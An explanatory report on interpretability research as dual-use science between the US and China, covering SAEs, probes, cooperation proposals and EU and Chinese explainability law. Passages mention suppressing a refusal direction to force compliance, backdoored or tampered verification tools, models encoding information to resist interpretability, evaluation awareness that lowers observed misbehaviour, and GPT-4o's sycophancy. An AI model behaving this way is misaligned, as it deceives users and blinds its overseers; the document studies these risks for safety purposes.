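# Interpretability research as dual-use science shared between rival states

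## What interpretability research is and why rivals might share it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. A modern language model is a neural network with billions of learned numbers. Its developers choose the training procedure that produces those numbers but not the numbers themselves, so they can build a system that writes working code without being able to explain how it does so. Researchers who look for the steps of the computation, and not just the inputs that most affected the output, call their work mechanistic interpretability. Worries about AI safety motivate much of this work.

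That link with safety has made interpretability a candidate for research that the United States and China could do together, or at least need not hide from each other. The objection is that people who understand a model better may also be able to build a better one.

### Weights, activations and features

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every word. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, each layer reads a long list of activations, computes something from it and adds the result to the numbers in the list. Most interpretability work studies this list or what the layers add to it.

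Reading the list one number at a time reveals little, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern spread across many numbers. Such a direction is called a feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues write the idea as h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation, each φ is a feature direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. They treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

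A toy model with only three activations shows how this works. Suppose it is answering a patient, in French, who fainted at home and insists that it was only stress. Three features are active: medicine, m = (0.6, 0.8, 0); agreeing with the user, a = (0.8, −0.6, 0); and French, f = (0, 0, 1). The activation is

h = 5m + 5a + 2f = (3, 4, 0) + (4, −3, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (7, 1, 2).

None of this is obvious from the numbers 7, 1 and 2, but anyone who knows the direction a can measure its strength by multiplying it with h entry by entry and adding up the results: 7 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0 = 5. Steering means adding or subtracting a feature while the model runs. Subtracting 5a gives (7, 1, 2) − (4, −3, 0) = (3, 4, 2), which is exactly 5m + 2f. The model still discusses medicine in French, but without the push towards agreement. Because the subtraction lowered the first number and raised the second,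 switching off a single neuron would not have had the same effect.

The fainting patient example comes from Barez and colleagues, who also describe how to find such a direction. Researchers write pairs of texts, one in which a speaker keeps a position under pressure and one in which the speaker gives in. They record the activations for both texts at one layer and average the differences across pairs.

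The toy example leaves out interference between features. Three dimensions have room for only three perpendicular directions, so a fourth feature would overlap with the others. If it pointed along (0.6, 0, 0.8), it would score 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.8 on the same activation, higher than any other feature, even though it is absent. Real models have far more dimensions and can keep their features nearly perpendicular, which reduces this interference but doesn't remove it. Researchers studying a real model also have to work out what its features are.

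A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn that list. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder D multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation, the second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets their relative weight. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it, sometimes using a language model to do so. Newer tools extend this method. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers or for two models at once, and circuit tracing follows how features affect one another to produce an output.

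When researchers already know what they want to find, they can use a probe instead. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as activations recorded during honest and deceptive answers, to detect one property in new activations. Probes take little compute, but they pick up correlations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that it is hard to distinguish a feature that recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it. They still think a detector that responds to both could be useful, since it would catch the mechanism too.

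### How far the methods can be trusted

One way to test how much an SAE misses is to replace a model's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data for the specific task and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

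Those experiments date from 2024, and SAE designs have improved since, but the later survey still raises doubts about the features themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the features come out the same. Features can also miss cases they should cover. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss that word without knowing it. Steering directions extracted from one set of examples also often work less well on related tasks.

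Interpretability has also had successes. Researchers have built models with hidden harmful behaviour that standard testing missed, and follow-up work in 2024 detected that behaviour from the models' activations. But examining a model's internals is not always more informative than reading its output. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Tools that translate activations into plain language gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcripts.

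The linguist Christopher Potts is enthusiastic about interpretability research, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. He discussed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, mechanistic analysis played no part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States. It records that by July 2026 some developers were using mechanistic methods alongside their other alignment tests, but that it was still unclear how much unique practical value the methods offered.

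Interpretability tools are reasonably good at suggesting what a model might be doing, and sometimes at detecting something that is there, but they are poor at showing that something is absent. A team that examines a thousand suspicious features and finds no deception has learned little about the features it did not examine.

### Who gets to look inside

All these methods need white-box access, which means being able to see a model's weights and activations. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The difference matters for any promise about how a model will behave in the future, because developers keep updating their systems. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes a proof by Bakman and colleagues that a fixed set of black-box tests cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned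 after an update.

White-box access depends on how a developer releases a model. Anyone in Beijing or San Francisco can download the weights of an open-weight model, then probe and steer it. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, and outsiders can only query it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Rivals can therefore already examine each other's open models in full, and the models they can't examine are mostly the newest and strongest.

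### Three terms from the argument about sharing

Research is dual-use when the same result can improve safety and also help somebody build more capable or more harmful systems. In 2024, for example, interpretability researchers found that chat models refuse harmful requests largely through one direction in their activations. A safety team can monitor that direction, but anyone who holds the weights can also suppress it to make the model comply. Barez and colleagues accept that their field is dual-use but deny that this justifies restricting it, since open publication lets others replicate results and discover failures. Their argument is about attackers and defenders, so a government worried about a competitor's progress would need a different answer.

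Capability spillover, a gain in performance or efficiency from safety research, is the part of the problem that such a government cares about. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls such gains "capability externalities". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This counts as a safety technique but also improves performance.

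Pre-competitive research is research that competitors can share because none of them expects to sell it or gain an advantage from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares it to the work of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but still collaborate on safety information and standards. Because the category depends on what competitors expect, a field can stop being pre-competitive as soon as someone finds a way to make money from the results.

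### The two claims

The argument for sharing is that understanding a model does not by itself give anyone a better one, while a serious accident could harm every country. There is a Cold War precedent for this. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because it was safer if both sides had them. Interpretability might also help verify that parties to an agreement are keeping their promises. Sharkey and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative uses, that it could authenticate states' compliance with AI treaties. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research to be one of the easier areas for rivals to share, mainly because it confirms claims already made about a system. Interpretability is not one of the four areas they assess, though, and their reasoning applies to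 it only in part. They warn that some verification methods could reveal previously unknown properties of a model, to a rival's advantage, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find such properties.

The case against sharing is that interpretability speeds up the development of capable and efficient models. Sharkey and colleagues, who are mostly interpretability researchers themselves, list this among the field's goals. Knowing how a model generates its output could show which parts of the computation it can skip. It could also help developers choose training data or distill a large model into a smaller one. Potts argues that many such gains have already happened, from a leading image classifier in 2013 to newer alternatives to the transformer. His list is long partly because he counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes much of the progress in network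 design a by-product of interpretability. The list is much shorter if the term covers only the structured methods described above, and the disagreement about how dangerous the field is to share depends partly on which definition people use.

Unreliable interpretability methods are a bigger problem for verifying an agreement than for building models. An engineer who gets a wrong hint from a feature loses a few days on an experiment that brings no improvement, while an inspector who gets a wrong answer may certify a violation as compliance. Interpretability could therefore be good enough to help build models well before it is good enough to verify an agreement about them.

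Even where spillover is real, it matters who benefits. Bucknall and colleagues separate research that advances the global frontier from research that advances one rival relative to another. If a published finding cuts everyone's training costs by a fifth, the frontier advances, but the competitors' ranking may not change. A state might still object, because it wanted the gain for itself or because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner. A rival's relative gain is more awkward for a leader, and open publication can still produce one. If the leading laboratory had already found the same technique privately, publishing it helps only those behind. Saving computation also helps a country more if it is short of chips.

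### Inspecting the other side's models

Countries that share a method can each apply it to their own models, but auditing a rival means applying it to the rival's models. Inspectors need no permission to examine open-weight models. For a closed model they would need white-box access, and giving them a full copy of the weights would hand over the model its owner is trying to protect. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem in arms control by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that inspectors saw what the treaty allowed and little more. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for inspecting the inside of a frontier model, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists as a research direction hardware that would let states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary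 information.

Publishing interpretability research makes it easy to share, but could also make inspections that rely on it less reliable. Barez and colleagues warn that once interpretability methods are public or in use, sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist them. A developer who wanted to deceive an inspector could presumably train a model to do the same.

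## Interpretability in proposals for US–China safety cooperation

Several research groups have drawn up lists of AI safety topics that Americans and Chinese could work on without endangering either country's security. Interpretability rarely appears on these lists by name, and one proposal mentions it only as a warning. Most lists sort topics by purpose, such as testing a model or checking whether a promise was kept, and interpretability is a method that could serve several purposes.

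### What could leak in a conversation

In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that experts from the US and China could safely discuss in Track II dialogues, which are talks between people who don't represent their governments. They organised the brief around two dangers.

Guest and Williams use "proliferation" to mean spreading information, secret or not, about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Their example is again reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would help a rival build safer models but also more useful ones, including offensive systems. They add that proliferation could make accidents more likely, because a narrower gap between developers gives each of them more reason to skimp on safety, and having more developers who can build powerful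 systems raises the chance that one of them is careless.

Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems already are. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or by accident. For example, mentioning that a company has started testing for a particular danger suggests that its models have become capable of it. A rival can plan around the strengths it learns of and target the weaknesses. Guest and Williams are less sure that such leaks would intensify a race, because the formal models they cite disagree.

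An interpretability result can disclose both a research method and information about a particular model. Suppose a laboratory reports that it found features for the steps of a cyberattack inside an unreleased model. The method would help others find such features in their own models, but the finding would also reveal that the unreleased model represents those steps. The same report about an open-weight model would disclose almost nothing about anyone's secret capabilities, because others could repeat the analysis themselves.

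Guest and Williams name three technical areas in which they think the risk of proliferation is low:

- Multi-agent safety is about keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another. Even simple algorithms can fail badly together, as they did in the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets. Research on this improves the interactions more than the individual systems.
- Power aversion aims to stop a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to acquire. If anything, this makes the system less capable.
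- Anomaly detection raises an alarm when a system behaves oddly or receives an input very unlike its training data. It is a safeguard, and false alarms can even slow a system down.

Any of these could still disclose capabilities if the techniques depend on details of particular systems.

Interpretability appears in a footnote rather than in the list. There Guest and Williams distinguish safety insights that make a system easier to steer from those that make it fundamentally more capable. Their example of the second kind is safety-motivated interpretability work, which seems to have contributed to longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and they cite a design called Hyena.

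The brief doesn't say that it leaves out interpretability because of the footnote, and one footnote about one design would be weak grounds for excluding a whole field. The brief also covers some interpretability indirectly. An anomaly detector that reads a model's activations is an interpretability tool under another name. Guest and Williams also recommend discussing the implications of published safety research and how much access auditors need, citing an argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers at a Track II meeting could therefore discuss most published interpretability work while staying within the brief's low-risk topics.

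### Four risks applied to interpretability

Bucknall and colleagues divide the risks more finely. Cooperation might advance the global frontier, improve one rival's relative position, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the digital infrastructure a country needs to defend, or give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of safety work for these risks, with roughly the following results.

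| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the global frontier | Unlikely when it confirms known properties | Unlikely, since protocols record existing knowledge | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a benchmark |
| Advances a rival | Possible if it uncovers unknown properties | Minimal | Less likely, since all partners get the same tools | Possible through techniques that draw out a model's best performance |
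| Exposes sensitive information | Possible in data centres and chip design | Avoidable by choice of topic | Possible when it builds on national infrastructure | Depends on the subject |
| Gives an opportunity for harm | Backdoors that let a party fake compliance | Little, though states may bend standards to their advantage | Misuse of shared computing, or backdoors | Little for joint benchmarks, more for joint testing |

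They conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but they don't advise against the other two. They mention interpretability only in an example of infrastructure, where they list NNsight, a toolkit for studying the internals of open-weight models, among software packages for research. The analysis below applies their four risks to interpretability, which they did not do.

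Interpretability research can advance the global frontier of AI capabilities when it reveals how models compute in general. A finding that certain layers waste computation is useful to anyone who trains models, but a probe that flags deception in one model is of little use for building the next. The risk of advancing capabilities is lowest for work on detecting a known problem and highest for basic research into mechanisms, because nobody can predict what that research will find.

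How a joint interpretability project would change the two countries' relative positions depends on what each contributes. Both can already read published papers, so the project would mainly add what papers leave out, such as the engineering experience needed to train a sparse autoencoder on a very large model, and perhaps the computing power to do it. The country that lacks these would gain more from the project.

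How much sensitive information a project exposes depends almost entirely on which model it studies. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but research on a closed model's internals could reveal its design, traces of its training data or its skill in areas such as biology. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that joint evaluations could cover subjects like false or biased output and avoid cyber-offence. An interpretability project could choose its subjects in the same way.

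The opportunity for harm is harder to manage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner developing verification tools could hide a backdoor that lets it feign compliance. Such a backdoor would be hard to catch in interpretability tools. Suppose the two countries train a sparse autoencoder together to look for deception, and one of them picks training data that leaves its dictionary without a feature for a certain kind of deception. The gap might not raise suspicion, since these dictionaries miss features even when nobody tampers with them. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. For interpretability, each country could also train its own dictionary on the same model and compare the results. But two dictionaries trained honestly often share fewer than half their features, so a mismatch would not be enough to prove sabotage.

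Joint work on detecting known problems in open-weight models looks about as safe as the areas Bucknall and colleagues favour, as long as each country checks the other's tools before relying on them. Joint work on the internals of a closed frontier model is at least as difficult as the joint testing they consider riskier.

### Scientists' statements and the case for a lead

Joint statements by scientists from both countries support interpretability research but say little about sharing it. The first Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, included interpretability among its research priorities, but its examples of work that competitors have reason to share were verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

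The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Guest and Williams credit them with identifying "red lines" that developers should not cross, and Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting, where participants showed interest in ways to verify claims about AI systems. Interpretability could help with this verification if its methods become reliable enough.

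Bucknall and colleagues place literature reviews, along with protocols, in the less challenging half of their list of forms of cooperation. The United States and China were among 30 countries that backed the 2024 interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the British government. Countries can jointly review how well interpretability works without sharing new techniques, although Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure could distort the result.

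In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ties interpretability to American competition with China. He describes a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He supports export controls on chips as a way to gain time. If the United States and other democracies are a year or two ahead when very powerful AI is close, he argues, they can use part of that lead to get interpretability working before they go further. He expects that if the United States and China reach that point together, neither will be able to slow down.

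Amodei urges other companies and academics to work on interpretability, and he wants developers to disclose their safety practices so they can learn from one another. He doesn't argue for keeping interpretability findings from China. But he also says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. This plan is hard to reconcile with treating the field as pre-competitive.

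The argument requires a lead long enough to allow a pause, and a leader willing to pause. The length of the lead was in doubt by September 2026, when Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that China was seen as only slightly behind at the cutting edge. The leading companies may also be unwilling to pause because they compete with each other, and one that paused could lose customers even if China did not catch up.

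An agreement with China could in principle gain the same time without a lead, if each country could check that the other was also holding back. Amodei has since argued for agreements too. In a September essay he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger. Later that month, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he asked the UN Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

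### The official dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

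The first session took place in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

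Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them an AI dialogue. Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. Trump had shown limited enthusiasm before meeting Xi, when, as Roytburg reported, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

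The governments planned the next round for November, and interpretability was not among its announced subjects. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected three subjects: a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a broader exchange in which China and other countries would have a full say. Shortly before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen, Bessent said the governments would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

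Interpretability is most likely to enter US–China safety cooperation through testing methods. Testers can stage a situation to see whether a model would evade human control, and with white-box access they can also read its activations as it acts. The alert channel might eventually need something similar. A government that hears of a runaway model will want to know why it escaped control and whether the government's own models could do the same, and a log of the model's actions may not explain that. More basic questions are still open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

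It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for November. Abiri suggested that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

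According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, but the existing cooperation has continued through years when the two governments barely discussed AI.

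### Which topics might survive the politics

Just before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a poll in the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six participants in unofficial (Track II) dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 on two measures: feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and value in reducing serious risks. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

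The topics with the highest combined scores were weapons threats that AI could enable (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel found all thirteen people through his professional connections or referrals, so the poll reflects the opinion of one network, and small differences in rank mean little. The gap between the two groups is more interesting, because the people who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic than the others.

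Kimmel does not single out interpretability as a topic. The leading topics are all threats that both governments have reasons to fear. An official can agree that terrorists should not get help with a pathogen without judging whether a research method works. Interpretability would more naturally enter talks later, for example as one way to test whether a biosecurity control has removed dangerous knowledge from a model or only taught it to refuse.

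Kimmel is also wary of mechanisms that exist only on paper. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Exchanges between researchers are less exposed to this problem because they are useful even when there is no crisis and don't depend on someone answering in an emergency.

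*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) shares the doubts about binding agreements and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants each country to reduce the risks of its own AI because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. They would still talk, so that both get better at safety and neither assumes the worst about the other. The talks don't require trust. The Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk, but a detailed conversation often makes it clear whether the other side has thought seriously about it.

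Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for looser export controls. Holding the first session within the trade consultations makes it harder to keep the two issues separate, especially since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September.

He does not mention interpretability. He most wants the countries to exchange ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities, though he admits that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb for deciding what to share is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

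A simple calculation shows how generous this rule is. Let A be the harm that a country expects from accidents with its rival's AI, and C the harm it expects from the rival's AI capabilities in competition and conflict. If the technique cuts A by 25% and raises C by 2%, sharing it changes the expected harm by

−0.25A + 0.02C.

Sharing a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable reduces a country's overall risk as long as the risk from its rival's capabilities is less than 12.5 times the risk from its rival's accidents. Even a country that fears those capabilities ten times as much as the accidents should therefore share the technique. If the technique instead makes the model 2% safer and 25% more capable, sharing helps only if the country fears accidents more than 12.5 times as much as capabilities.

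In practice nobody can measure A and C this precisely, or say what "25% safer" means. The rule is also hard to apply to interpretability findings, because it needs both percentages before anyone decides to share, and a finding about how models work can acquire new uses years later. For example, the research that Guest and Williams connect with longer context was motivated by safety. The rule suits finished tools better. A deception probe has a definite purpose, and its developers can measure how often it catches a lie and whether using it makes the model more capable.

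When a direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing. For interpretability, that could mean the two countries compare their experience of when a probe's result can be trusted, without sharing their unpublished research on how models compute.

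## Explainability in EU and Chinese law

European and Chinese rules both contain duties to make AI systems transparent or explainable. If those duties covered research on a model's internal computations, scientists from rival states could say that governments had already endorsed that research. But in law, explainability usually means only that people affected by a system, or businesses using it, can find out why it produced a result. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, and although the EU is not one of the two rivals, the Act binds American and Chinese developers who offer their systems in Europe.

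### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Article 13* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output. The article does not require the provider to trace the computation that produced the output.

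*Article 86* in the same European Commission text gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers make using high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer has often bought the system from another company and may have only black-box access to it, so it would be the wrong party to ask for an account of the model's internal computations.

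The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argued that this would make it secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the older GDPR right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was denied a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the system had used their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complete mechanistic account of the model, if anyone could produce one, would therefore fail the legal test unless someone also turned it into a short explanation.

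The EU changed the dates in July 2026 by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that these include credit assessment. Article 13 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

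The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which started to apply on 2 August 2026 as originally scheduled. But probably no one can use it yet, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive also stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that buys a credit model in early 2027 and never alters it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, in which case its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

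### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Most models that interpretability researchers study fall under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 53 requires developers to document a model's design, training and testing, and to tell businesses that build on the model what they need to know. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find.

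Neither article mentions interpretability, but Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The 2026 amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises directly and explain them, and to fine companies that refuse. Officials could use these powers to ask for a model's activations, but the law does not require them to.

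The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting these duties. Its safety chapter gives examples of suitable evaluation methods: question sets, tasks, benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Interpretability is not on the list. For monitoring after release, developers who sign the Code commit to giving outside evaluators the most capable version of the model, a version with the fewest safety restrictions, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. They do not commit to providing activations at that stage.

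The Code comes closest to addressing interpretability in an appendix on the resources that evaluators need before release. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reads the appendix as giving a developer's own evaluators access to activations and other internal data where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as giving that access to independent evaluators. Under Apollo's reading the Code changes little, because a developer's staff can already see inside the model. Access for independent evaluators would be a larger change, since *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes most external assessments as confined to inputs and outputs. Under either reading, the Code gives evaluators data they could use for interpretability but does not require them to use it that way.

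That could change without any change to the text. The Code calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and Apollo argues that for some dangers the state of the art now includes reading activations. Its reason is that some models can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave better as a result. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model, removing the passages in which the model reasoned about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words suggested unwritten awareness at 6.5%.

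Apollo tests models for the leading laboratories, so it has an interest in wider access. Because probes pick up correlations, the 6.5% is only an estimate. Still, an evaluator who reads only the transcripts cannot check it. If the AI Office agreed that transcript-only evaluations were incomplete, the Code's signatories would have to do some interpretability work to keep their promise.

### Chinese rules

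China has no general AI law as of late 2026, although Chinese legal scholars have published drafts of one. It regulates AI through narrower rules, many of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Two of these rules require providers to explain how their AI services work. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and the interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023.

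| Rule | Article | Duty of the company providing the service | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 12 | Encouraged to make its rules for searching, ranking and displaying content more transparent and explainable | Users |
| Recommendation algorithms | 16 | Say that it uses an algorithm, and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings | Users |
| Recommendation algorithms | 17 | Explain uses of an algorithm that have a major effect on users' rights and interests | Affected users |
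| Recommendation algorithms | 24 | File the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people | Regulator |
| Generative AI | 4 | Take effective measures to make the service more transparent | Not specified |
| Generative AI | 10 | State whom the service suits and what it is for | Users |
| Generative AI | 19 | During an inspection, explain the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm's mechanisms | Regulator |

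Article 19 of the generative AI measures is worded most like a requirement for mechanistic interpretability, since inspectors can demand an explanation of an algorithm's "mechanisms". If that meant a complete account of how a large language model computes its answers, every chatbot provider in China would be breaking the law, because no developer can give one. A company can more plausibly comply by describing the model's architecture, training and filters, which doesn't require knowing what the model's internal features represent.

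China also has a 2023 standard for assessing the security of machine learning, which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues describe in their comparison of Chinese and American documents. It calls for adversarial tests that cover a range of attackers, from those who see only inputs and outputs to those with full control of the model's internals. Testers who follow the standard need white-box access, but they use it to find out whether an attack works, which doesn't require understanding why it works.

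Official Chinese guidance comes closer to what interpretability researchers are trying to do. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released in 2024 by the Chinese standards committee TC260, begins its list of risks from models and algorithms with "risks of explainability". It says that deep learning works as a black or grey box, which makes it hard to correct faulty outputs or trace their cause. It recommends continually improving explainability until developers can clearly explain a system's internal structure and reasoning in a way that reflects how the system actually reached its result. Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act set no comparable goal. The framework is not binding, however, and it doesn't say how developers should reach this goal.

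Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the version's main additions as warnings about open-weight models, lost jobs, weapons and loss of human control, and reports nothing new on explainability. To guard against loss of control, version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages. These measures can stop a system without anyone understanding its internals.

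The framework could still shape binding rules. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. If TC260 wrote a standard on explainability, it would have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. So far, Sheehan and Singer write, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and regulators can check a chatbot's answers for that without examining the model's internals.

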